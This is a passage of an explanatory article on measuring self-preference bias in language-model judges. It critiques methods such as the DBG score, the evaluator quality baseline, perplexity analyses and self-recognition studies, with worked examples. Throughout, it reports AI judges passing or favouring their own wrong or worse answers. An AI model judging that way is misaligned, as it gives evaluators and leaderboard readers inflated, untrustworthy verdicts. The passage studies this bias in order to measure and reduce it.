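| Strict, adds 0.5 to its own answer | 6.5 | 5 | −0.5 | 82% | +9 points |
| Flat, no self-preference | 6.75 | 6.25 | −0.25 | 62% | −11 points |

With ratings, the lenient judge has a positive DBG score although it doesn't favour itself, and the strict judge has a negative one although it does. Pairwise choices give the correct result for both, because a constant shift in scores cancels out. Chen and colleagues used pairwise choices, so leniency can't explain their results, but applying their definition to ratings would measure leniency as well as self-preference. The score comparison in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues does this, but their primary measure compares ranks, which leniency doesn't affect.

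*K-Bench* corrects ratings for leniency with the double subtraction used in the three-model table. It takes a judge's raw self-other gap and subtracts the gap in the other judges' ratings. In the example, the lenient judge would correctly get 0 and the strict judge +0.5. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strictest of the benchmark's three judges, was markedly less strict with itself. The calculation is equivalent to the regression with every slope fixed at 1, so it doesn't correct for flat judges.

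A judge's general scoring style can also distort pairwise DBG scores. The flat judge in the table gets −11 points when its own answer is better, and would get +11 if its own answer were worse by the same amount. This makes it hard to interpret one of Chen and colleagues' main findings, that larger models favour themselves less. They compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama 3.1 70B, and the DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, but only 2.1 for the one with 14 billion. However, a judge that chooses at random will pick its own answer half the time, however bad that answer is. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest Qwen model picked its own answer almost exactly half the time when the gold judges preferred the other one.

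DBG scores also depend on how close the two answers are in quality. When the answers are equally good, a half-point bonus raises a judge's chance of picking its own by 12 percentage points. When the judge's own answer is better by three points, the same bonus adds less than 2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' derivation includes this scaling, so a lower DBG score against a different opponent doesn't necessarily mean less self-preference.

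To check the gold judges, Chen and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The people preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time and the gold judges did so 66% of the time, but they agreed on only 74 of the pairs. With that many disagreements, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so the check can't show that the gold judges are accurate enough to support a DBG score of 2 points. An error of that size is far too small to explain a score of 42, although such a score could still come from poor judgment.

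A panel of models doesn't solve the problem of different tastes either, because adding judges doesn't remove a tendency they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of .87 with its length, compared with .44 for people's ratings. These ratings described the text rather than scoring its quality, but they suggest that language models attend to length more closely than people do.

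A tendency that the judge shares with the gold judges can help when measuring self-preference. If they all score long answers higher by the same amount, subtracting the gold judges' scores removes that effect, whereas subtracting human scores would leave it in. But the gold judges may then score the worse answer higher. A result is therefore more convincing if it holds with both gold judges and human scores as the reference, as the main results of Spiliopoulou and colleagues did.

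### Matching answers of equal quality

Evaluators can also avoid human ratings by comparing only answers that outside judges consider equally good. A fair judge should then prefer its own answer about as often as the other one.

In one application of this idea, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 prompts from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with the equal ones, seeing every pair in both orders. Self-preference was how often a model picked its own answer both times, minus how often it picked a given answer both times when neither was its own.

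Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Models that wrote better answers were no less biased. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preference, at −0.23.

The baseline corrects for position bias, but it can't remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, as it was meant to. It includes every pair twice, with each answer taking a turn as the "given" one. If the judge picks the longer answer both times, the pair counts as one success and one failure. The baseline therefore equals half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts, whatever its preferences. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them will still seem to favour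 itself.

An inconsistent judge can also look fair. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own answer both times in 0.7% of pairs, and its baseline was also 0.7%. But it gave consistent verdicts on only about 1.4% of the baseline pairs, so we can't tell from the near-zero difference whether it favours itself.

The larger problem is that the matched answers may not have been equal in quality. Answers from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, counted as equal to 1,004 of the 1,900 competing answers, some from models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The outside judges probably missed many real differences. When two answers get the same imprecise score, the stronger model's answer is more likely to be better, so strong models will tend to look biased toward their own answers, just as they do when human scores are noisy. This could have inflated the measured self-preference of LongCat-Flash-Chat and DeepSeek-V3.2,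 which both wrote good answers. It can't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote good answers but preferred those of other models.

The same experiment also tested a prompt meant to reduce self-preference. It asked the judge to decide which answer was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing an overall winner. The idea was that a familiar style would be less likely to sway five separate decisions than a single one. Among the four most biased models, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%. It fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average drop for the other three was less than 20%. The prompt allowed the judge to return only one letter, so it isn't clear whether the judges made the five comparisons.

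### Subtracting the estimated bias

An evaluator who has estimated a judge's self-preference can subtract it from the scores the judge gives its own outputs. In the example with a slope of 0.8, the judge gives its own output 0.65. Subtracting the self-preference of 0.25 leaves 0.40, the score the judge would have given the same output from another model. The corrected score still reflects the judge's severity and slope, so it can be compared with the judge's scores for other models but not with human scores.

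Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend this correction for new outputs that resemble those in the original data. The resemblance matters because their estimates varied by dimension and type of task, so an average based mostly on open questions could overcorrect the scores of summaries. Self-preference, like severity, needs a new estimate when the prompt or the judge's version changes.

Subtracting estimated self-preference from a model's score can also penalise the model for being good. Suppose noisy human scores produce a false self-preference of 0.04 for the best model in a comparison. Subtracting that 0.04 would rank the model below a rival that is really 0.02 worse.

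Similar problems arise when a judge only marks answers right or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, the share of its answers that the judge accepts is 0.9*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.6*a*. The evaluator can recover the accuracy by subtracting 0.3 from this share and dividing by 0.6. The evaluator estimates the 90% and 30% rates from a sample of answers that people have also marked.

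This correction works as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that these rates may differ, which makes comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for one model. Suppose the judge and a rival are each right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from either model. Because of self-preference, it accepts 40% of its own wrong answers but only 30% of the rival's. It therefore accepts 70% of its own answers and 66% of the rival's. A correction that uses the 30% rate for both models gives the rival the right accuracy, 60%, but gives the judge 66.7%, widening its false lead from 4 points to almost 7.

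Human mistakes affect this correction too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the judge's error rates then measure how often it disagrees with the annotators, not how often it is wrong. An evaluator who knows the annotators' error rates can adjust for them, provided the annotators and the judge don't tend to be wrong about the same answers.

Evaluators can correct for unequal error rates by calibrating the judge separately for its own outputs. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest doing this with *stratified prediction-powered inference* when there are many judge scores but few human ones. The evaluator groups the outputs by dimension and by whether they come from the judge's model family. People score a sample from each group, and the evaluator uses the average difference between their scores and the judge's to correct for the whole group.

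Suppose a judge gives its own family's outputs an average score of 0.95 and other models' outputs an average of 0.93. In the samples that humans also scored, the judge's scores average 0.03 above the human scores for its own family and 0.01 above them for the others. Subtracting these differences gives both groups a corrected average of 0.92.

The human-scored samples have to be large enough to measure the differences in question. If the gap between the judge's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across outputs, a sample of 100 gives a correction with a standard error of 0.02, which is as large as the lead the correction is meant to remove. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 1,600 human-scored outputs in each group.

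## When a judge's own mistakes look like self-preference

A reference score can show that a judge chose the worse of two answers, but not why. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It answers "Sydney", and when it later has to choose between that answer and another model's "Canberra", it chooses "Sydney" again. This looks like self-preference, but the model would have chosen "Sydney" whoever had written it, because the same error led to both its answer and its verdict.

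A judge with no firm belief guesses instead, and it will pick anyone else's wrong answer as often as its own.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. This judge accepted a wrong answer whenever the judge had given the same one. This raised the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from its own provider, and lowered the scores of stronger models, because the judge rejected right answers that differed from its own. Such a judge gives itself full marks, but it would do the same for any other model with the same answers.

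### Justified and harmful self-preference

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks whose answers a program can check: 500 mathematics problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the Python exercises in MBPP+, which come with test cases. (They are a different group from the one that devised the DBG score.)

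Eleven open-weight judges each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The opponents were the same for every judge and ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Two conflicting choices also counted as a tie.

Chen and colleagues call any vote for one's own answer self-preference, even a deserved one. To separate the two cases, they kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and calculated two figures:

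- The *justified share* (they say "legitimate") is how often the judge's own answer was right, out of the cases where the judge picked it.
- The *harmful rate* is how often the judge picked its own answer, out of the cases where that answer was wrong and the opponent's was right.

Stronger models picked their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. The share of these picks that were justified was about 97% for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B in mathematics, and 81% to 89% on the other two tasks. For Llama 3.2 3B it was between 33% and 53%. A high share is partly automatic, because a model that is right on 97% of the questions where it and its opponent differ can reach 97% by always voting for itself.

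The harmful rate doesn't have this problem, and it tended to rise with ability. In mathematics it was 57% for the two smallest Qwen judges, 71% for the 32-billion-parameter one and 86% for the largest. The rise was less regular among the four Llama judges, whose rates in mathematics were all between 29% and 40%, and the link with ability was weak for code.

The 86% also rests on little data. It is an average that gives each opponent equal weight, and Qwen2.5 72B had a harmful rate of 100% against each of the five weaker opponents, 50% against Mistral Small and 53% against GPT-4o. A model of that size rarely fails a problem that a much smaller one solves, so the 100% rates come from few examples. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had only 20 examples for this judge.

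A higher harmful rate doesn't have to mean more undeserved votes overall. Roytburg and colleagues split the pairwise DBG score into two parts:

bias = (share of questions where own answer is worse) × (harmful rate) − (share where it is better) × (rate of failing to pick it)

A judge can have twice the harmful rate of another and still have a lower bias, as two invented judges show. The weak judge writes the worse answer on 60% of questions, has a harmful rate of 40%, and fails to pick its own answer in 30% of the cases where that answer is better. Its bias is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.12. The strong judge writes the worse answer on 10% of questions, has a harmful rate of 80%, and misses 5% of its better answers. Its bias is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.05 = +0.035.

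Chen and colleagues interpret the rising rate as overconfidence, meaning that stronger models are surer of their answers even when they are wrong. A selection effect could produce the same rise. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes come from very hard questions and firm misconceptions. A judge with a firm misconception will favor answers that share it, whichever model wrote them.

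### Reasoning before the verdict

In those comparisons the judge returned only a verdict. Chen and colleagues also let five of the judges reason first, in about 100 to 240 tokens (word fragments) for mathematics. They then replaced the five with versions trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which wrote roughly 800 to 1,500 tokens. Averaging over the five judges gives these harmful rates:

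| Task | Verdict only | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| Code (MBPP+) | 52% | 32% | 11% |

The first two columns are a fair comparison because the same models judged the same answers. The comparison with the third is less certain because the retrained models also wrote new answers, so they made different mistakes.

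Reasoning helped least on factual questions. That makes sense if many of the errors come from missing knowledge, since a judge can recheck a calculation but can't work out a fact it never learned. A judge that checks answers properly will reject more wrong answers from every model, so the drop doesn't show that reasoning reduces favouritism.

### The evaluator quality baseline

Roytburg and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, added the missing comparison. Their *evaluator quality baseline* measures how often a judge votes for another model's wrong answer to a question that the judge itself got wrong. It works as follows:

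1. Find a question that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right.
2. Find other models that also got it wrong. Their answers are the *matched answers*.
3. Have the judge compare its own wrong answer with the opponent's right one, in both orders, and record the average probability it gives to its own.
4. Have it compare each matched answer with the same right answer in the same way.
5. Subtract the average from step 4 from the figure in step 3, then average the differences over all such questions.

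The question and the right answer stay the same, so any difference has to come from the wrong answer. On open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, an answer counts as wrong if outside judges preferred the opponent's.

In this invented example, the right option is always A:

| Question | Judge's wrong answer | Vote for own answer | Matched wrong answer | Vote for matched answer | Difference |
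|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 90% | C | 90% | 0 |
| 2 | B | 80% | B | 80% | 0 |
| 3 | D | 70% | B | 30% | +40 |
| 4 | C | 60% | D | 40% | +20 |
| Average | | 75% | | 60% | +15 |

The judge votes for its own answers 75% of the time, but it also votes for another model's wrong answers 60% of the time. With that 60% as the baseline, only the remaining 15 percentage points could be self-preference.

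### What remains after the subtraction

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to four earlier studies, with 16 judges and nine datasets. The averages below come from their results for each judge. A "result" is one judge on one dataset, and the excess is the difference from step 5, in percentage points.

| Task | Results | Vote for own wrong answer | Excess | Average reduction | Results with a significant excess |
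|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 11 | 39% | +2.0 | 99% | 2 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 11 | 33% | +4.4 | 87% | 7 |
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 11 | 49% | +6.9 | 93% | 7 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 38% | +6.6 | 79% | 5 |
| Translation | 3 | 32% | +4.8 | 83% | 3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 3 | 35% | +11.0 | 68% | 3 |
| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 3 | 33% | −2.5 | 109% | 1 |
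| News summaries (two datasets) | 4 | 48% | −20.7 | 143% | 0 |

The paper reports a 98.76% reduction for mathematics and calls it a near-total collapse. That figure is the average of the judges' percentage reductions, and a judge's reduction exceeds 100% when it votes for its own wrong answers less often than for matched ones. Llama 3.3 70B's reduction of 118% therefore helps offset Qwen2.5 72B's 63%. The Qwen judge still voted for its own wrong answers 20 points more often than for matched ones.

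Self-preference survived more clearly on MMLU. The excess was 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 19 for Qwen2.5 72B and 17 for Qwen2.5 32B, and it rose with each larger model in the Qwen and Llama families. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that training may have given models stylistic preferences in how they argue for an answer.

The baseline removed most of the measured self-preference, but 28 of the 54 results across all the tasks still showed a significant excess. About three would do so by chance if no judge favoured itself, so there is still evidence of some self-preference.

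The correction also changes which judges look worst. On AlpacaEval, the highest uncorrected rate belonged to Qwen2.5 0.5B, the near-random judge from the DBG experiments. It chose matched answers just as often as its own, so its excess was about zero. Qwen2.5 32B had the lowest uncorrected rate, at 22%, but its excess was 12 points, the second highest of the eight judges. On code, Qwen2.5 72B went from one of the lowest uncorrected rates to the highest excess. Someone choosing a judge by its uncorrected rate could easily reject a near-random judge and keep one that favours its own answers.

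The full paper and the conference's summaries word the headline figures differently. The full paper says that 51% of earlier *findings* remain significant, which fits the 28 of 54, while the ICML abstract by Roytburg and colleagues says 51% of *examples*. The full paper also says that the judges' uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The plain-language summary instead says that 89.6% of reported *instances* show no sign of self-preference, which can't be right if about half the results remain significant. The 89.6% is best read as the average reduction in measured self-preference.

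The paper also has smaller errors. For example, the text reports that Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49% to 3.2% on AlpacaEval, but the main results show a fall from 39.1% to 6.8%.

Roytburg and colleagues also retested the effect of having judges reason before giving a verdict. With reasoning, the average excess across the five judges rose from 2 to 9 points in mathematics, but fell from 13 to 3 on MMLU and from 5 to 2 on code. They write that self-preference rose on MMLU. The uncorrected rate did rise for four judges, but the excess fell for all five. The comparison is rough because the runs with reasoning covered many more questions, but it does not support treating the whole drop that Chen and colleagues found as a drop in favouritism.

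### Whether the matched answers are a fair control

The baseline works well for a judge that is guessing, because such a judge gives any wrong answer about half its votes. It works less well for a judge with a firm misconception, which will reject a matched answer that contains a different mistake. In the invented example, the whole excess comes from questions 3 and 4, where the matched model chose a different wrong option. The judge might have voted for option D on question 3 whichever model had chosen it.

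Even models of similar ability often make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only .21 between the errors of ten judges. Those were errors in judging rather than answering, but they give some idea of how much models' mistakes can differ.

Roytburg and colleagues argue that uncertainty is the main cause. They measured how undecided the judge's votes were by their *entropy*, which is highest when the two options each get 50%. Entropy was similar for the judge's own wrong answers and for matched ones (a correlation of .85). This similarity is weak evidence against self-preference because entropy doesn't depend on which option is ahead. If a judge gives its own wrong answer 80% in one vote and a matched one 20% in another, the entropy is 0.72 bits both times, despite the 60-point difference.

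A better test keeps only matched answers with the same final answer as the judge's. If the judge simply believes that answer, it should vote for both versions equally. Roytburg and colleagues ran this test on mathematics, MMLU and code, and another that used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Three judges had a clear excess in at least one of these tests:

| Judge | All matched answers | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
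|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | +12.8 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +11.6 | +11.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.4 | +13.5 | +2.1 |

When the matched model had given the same wrong answer, the other eight judges' excess was at or below zero. The three exceptions are among the largest models tested. A shared misconception can't explain their excess, because both models gave that same answer, so they must be responding to something else in the text, such as the working or the writing style.

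This is the best evidence in the study that strong judges favour their own mistakes, but it isn't conclusive. With only the two closest models, Qwen2.5 72B's excess is about twice its standard error, and the other two judges' excesses are indistinguishable from zero. The averages in this check also differ from the main results for some judges. For example, Gemma 2 27B averages −6.8 points here with all matched answers, but +3.6 in the main results for the same three tasks.

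Some wrong answers are also worse than others. A strong model's failed solution may contain one slip near the end, while a weak model's makes no sense from the start. Matching two such answers can make a strong judge look biased, as can unequal matches made using outside scores. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but point out that a much stronger model would share few of the judge's failures and so supply few matched answers. The judges' win rates against their opponents were also close to those of the matched models (a correlation of .85).

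The news summaries suggest that the matching can fail badly. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo voted for their own worse summaries about half the time, but for matched summaries from other models 67% to 70% of the time. The judges might be biased against their own summaries, but the matched summaries might also have been better. GPT-4's were matched with summaries from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, which could be worse than the opponent's and still better than GPT-4's. If a mismatch in quality can make a judge seem to underrate its own summaries by 20 points, it could also make a judge seem to favor its own work by several points elsewhere.

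Neither the harmful rate nor the baseline covers questions where both answers are equally good, as chat replies often are. Both measures would therefore miss a judge that favours its own answer only in those cases.

A last difficulty is that the matched model may be related to the judge. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 75% of the time, for a sibling model's wrong answers 70% of the time, and for an unrelated model's 55% of the time. Its excess is 20 points over the unrelated model but only 5 over the sibling, because subtracting the sibling's rate removes the judge's preference for its family along with its error. Roytburg and colleagues allowed relatives as matched models, but when they left relatives out, the average excess rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 points.

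That average covers many judges, so it could hide a larger change for a judge, such as a Qwen model, that has many models from its own family in the pool. Choosing the models closest to the judge in ability may make the problem worse, since these can include models from its family. Excluding the family doesn't fully solve the problem, because an unrelated model may write much as the judge does.

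## When a judge's general taste matches its own writing

Some judges reward a feature in every model's text and also show it strongly in their own writing. The feature could be length, a format, a tone or a habit of stating assumptions. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) gives an example in which a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see physical objects, and then gave its list. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only a list. People and GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the simple version, while GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4 might have preferred an answer with that careful opening no matter which model wrote it.

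### Two definitions of the same bonus

Such a preference is part of GPT-4's general style under one definition, because the same rule applies to every model's text, but it is self-preference in effect under another, because the rule helps GPT-4 and hurts GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The first definition concerns why the judge gave the score, and whether a rival that wrote the same way would get the same bonus. The second concerns who benefits when an evaluator chooses this judge. A leaderboard reader may care only about the second, since an undeserved lead is misleading whatever its cause. Someone trying to fix the judge needs the first, because the right fix depends on the cause. If the judge favors long answers, hiding the author's name won't remove that preference, and barring the judge from scoring its own outputs will still leave the bonus in place for every other long-winded model.

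Controlling for a judge's severity can't remove the effect of its taste, because severity is a single number applied to all targets, while taste raises some targets' scores more than others'. For example, a judge might add 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, while the panel's scores don't depend on length.

| Target | Average length | Judge's deviation from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 words | −1.2 |
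| Model B | 200 words | −1.0 |
| Model C | 300 words | −0.8 |
| The judge itself | 500 words | −0.1 |

The judge scores the other three models one point too low on average, and compared with that baseline, its own outputs seem to get 0.9 points too much. But its deviations rise with length, and extending this trend predicts a deviation of −0.4 for its own 500-word outputs. The taste for length therefore accounts for 0.6 of the 0.9 points, leaving 0.3 unexplained. This split is uncertain because none of the other models wrote more than 300 words. Pairwise comparisons wouldn't help, since a column contrast or a DBG score would also include the full effect of the taste for length unless the other judges had the same taste.

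The first definition has a problem if the rule can be arbitrarily narrow. A judge that doesn't know who wrote a text can favour it only for its features, so apart from noise it must give identical texts the same score. The rule "reward whatever reads exactly like GPT-4" technically applies to every model, but hardly any model besides GPT-4 could benefit from it. A taste is convincingly general only if the judge also rewards the feature in other models' outputs, and if those outputs vary enough in that feature to show this.

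### Familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues proposed a taste that would favour almost any model's own writing, namely a preference for familiar text. They measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is how unpredictable a text is to a particular model. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

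perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as though the model had faced four equally likely tokens each time. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it chose tokens that it had given high probabilities.

Wataoka and colleagues used data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. They first measured self-preference by how much more often a judge agreed with people when people preferred the judge's own answer. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.52, was the largest among eight models.

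That figure partly reflects how good GPT-4's answers were. People preferred them in 88% of the pairs, and people make mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer was really better in 95% of pairs and people picked the better answer 90% of the time. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, because most of the votes against it would be errors. The judge's score would be the difference, 0.67, even though it didn't favour any model.

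The perplexity analysis doesn't depend on this score. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge preferred the first answer in each group with how often people did. Four of the six models they could test (two Vicuna models, Koala and an OpenAssistant model) favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. So did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a further test.

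They then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For the same four models, the preference for predictable text was about equally strong in both groups. This is the result we would expect from a general taste, because equally predictable answers would benefit equally whether the judge or another model wrote them.

All of these models are weak by current standards, and GPT-4 is missing from the analysis because its perplexities weren't available. A preference for predictable text isn't always a fault, because high-perplexity text may be garbled or may concern a subject with little coverage in the model's training data.

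### Likelihood and family preference

*Who Judges Matters* tested whether familiarity could explain family preference. It recorded the log-probability that each judge gave to the first 400 characters of each response. The average per token was −0.69 for responses from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, or perplexities of about 2 and 4.

With controls for quality, length and style, the same-family coefficient was 0.299 in log-odds, so the judge had about 35% higher odds of choosing a response if it came from the judge's own family. Also controlling for the difference in likelihood between the two responses cut the coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds. The effect was still statistically significant.

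*Who Judges Matters* rejects the interpretation that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. One reason is that adding a strong predictor to a logistic regression changes the scale of the other coefficients, even if it is unrelated to the other predictors. This usually makes the coefficients larger, so it probably didn't cause the 61% fall in the family-preference coefficient, but it means that the percentage isn't a share of a fixed total.

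A more serious problem is that something else could make a text both predictable and attractive to the judge. Suppose a developer trains all its models to open medical answers with a warning. A judge from that family will find the warning predictable and will also reward it. Its log-probabilities will track its verdicts, even if it would have rewarded the same warning just as much in unfamiliar words. Predictability could also reflect real quality that the controls missed. The 61% therefore measures how far family and predictability overlap in the data. It doesn't show what would happen if someone changed predictability alone.

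The same study also used a text-embedding model to measure more broadly how similar the judge's writing was to the target's, but this similarity didn't predict the verdicts (*p* = .91). The measure captures overall meaning and style but can easily miss lists, formatting or hedging. Chen and colleagues, who devised the DBG score, did find that a judge's response style and post-training data affect self-preference.

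Models from different developers can also be alike. *Who Judges Matters* cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that judges favour models that function similarly to them. One model may have been trained on another's outputs, or both may have been trained on the same data. Including such models in a baseline can hide self-preference, just as including models from the judge's own family can.

### Criteria that leave little room for taste

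A judge's taste in prose should matter less when the judge only has to say whether a program will pass a particular test. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge their own and one another's outputs against yes-or-no criteria. For two of the three benchmarks, a program could check every verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and the part of LiveCodeBench they used has 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. The third, HealthBench, has more subjective criteria for medical chats, so they used a majority vote of five judges as the reference.

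Their measure looks only at criteria that an output fails:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The division removes leniency that raises both shares by the same factor, and the baseline leaves out models from the judge's family. However, the size of the ratio depends heavily on the baseline:

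| Judge | Benchmark | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | LiveCodeBench | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | IFEval | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.03 |

GPT-OSS passed its own failures 17 percentage points more often than other models' failures, and Claude Sonnet passed its own 13 points more often. These gaps are similar, but dividing each judge's pass rate on its own failures by its pass rate on other models' failures gives a ratio more than three times as large for one judge as for the other. Gemma passed nearly everything, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04.

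Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1 on LiveCodeBench. On IFEval, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but few were clearly so. Taste is unlikely to explain the LiveCodeBench results, but a judge could have repeated the mistake it made when writing the code. Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's code with Claude Sonnet's using only tests that both had failed, and GPT-5's ratio was still 5.5. This comparison controls for test difficulty, but the two programs could have failed the tests for different reasons.

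On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency predicted. A general taste that matches its own writing could explain this. If so, we would expect more self-preference on criteria about communication quality than on criteria about accuracy, but Pombal and colleagues found no such difference.

They also tested length, perplexity and self-recognition as explanations by recalculating the ratio for particular groups of outputs:

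| Outputs compared | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter of the judge's own outputs | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Longest quarter of the judge's own outputs | 5.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Most predictable quarter of all outputs | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Own outputs that the judge identified as its own | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Own outputs that the judge did not identify | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.09 |

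If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio would be 1 among equally predictable outputs. It was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), so familiarity probably doesn't fully explain self-preference on code. Little or no self-preference remained on the other two benchmarks. But the group compared was a quarter of all outputs, wide enough that the judge's own may still have been the most predictable in it. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be useful.

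The 1.48 also doesn't show how much familiarity explains. The perplexity test covered only the nine open-weight judges, whose ordinary LiveCodeBench ratios average about 1.8. That average is well inside the interval, so matching on perplexity may have had no effect.

Self-preference rose with length on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. Pombal and colleagues examined each property separately, so their results can't show how much self-preference would remain after matching on all three.

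### Whether judges recognise their own text

The split by self-recognition suggests a different mechanism, in which the judge identifies a text as its own and favours it for that reason, which would be favouritism in the ordinary sense. The idea goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They use "recognise" to mean only that a model can pick out its own text, and don't claim that it has any concept of itself.

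GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 2,000 news articles. Given two summaries, GPT-4 correctly identified the one it had written 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on this task, using summaries of 500 articles, and both became more than 90% accurate. Self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition.

Panickssery and colleagues considered whether training models to recognize their own summaries had also made them better writers, which would justify their higher self-preference. Judges slightly preferred the summaries written before the training, so it had not. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. In these models, self-preference changed with self-recognition in the same linear relationship. The researchers call this evidence for a causal link but not proof.

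The line relating recognition and preference scores could come from an answering habit learned in training. Both questions used the same system prompt, which told the model to reply with only "1" or "2", so a model trained to give the number of its own summary might keep doing so when asked which summary it prefers. The unrelated training tasks don't rule this out. A model trained to pick the longer summary might do so for both questions, and it would then also fall on the line, with both scores high if it wrote long summaries and both low if it wrote short ones.

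Panickssery and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a model recognises its own text by its length. They argue that length would then be part of how recognition works, so it wouldn't undermine their explanation. But a judge that liked long text and never used length to identify the author would produce the same data.

Recognition is also harder when a judge sees one text at a time. In that test, only GPT-4 could usefully tell authors apart, and it rarely claimed any text as its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim everything. This fits Pombal and colleagues' finding that self-preference on IFEval was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than in individual scoring. It also suggests caution about their split by self-recognition, because a judge that claims whatever looks correct to it would produce the same pattern as one that favours whatever it recognises.

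### Disguising the author

Panickssery and colleagues changed the judge, while Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the text being judged. Five judges answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices, then compared their own answers with those of other models. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge was wrong and the other model was right. When they replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms, judges recognised and voted for their own answers less often.

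Worse wording doesn't seem to be the reason. Human raters found the original and altered versions equally good in a check of 500 examples. Judges also reacted less to the same kind of change when comparing two answers from other models.

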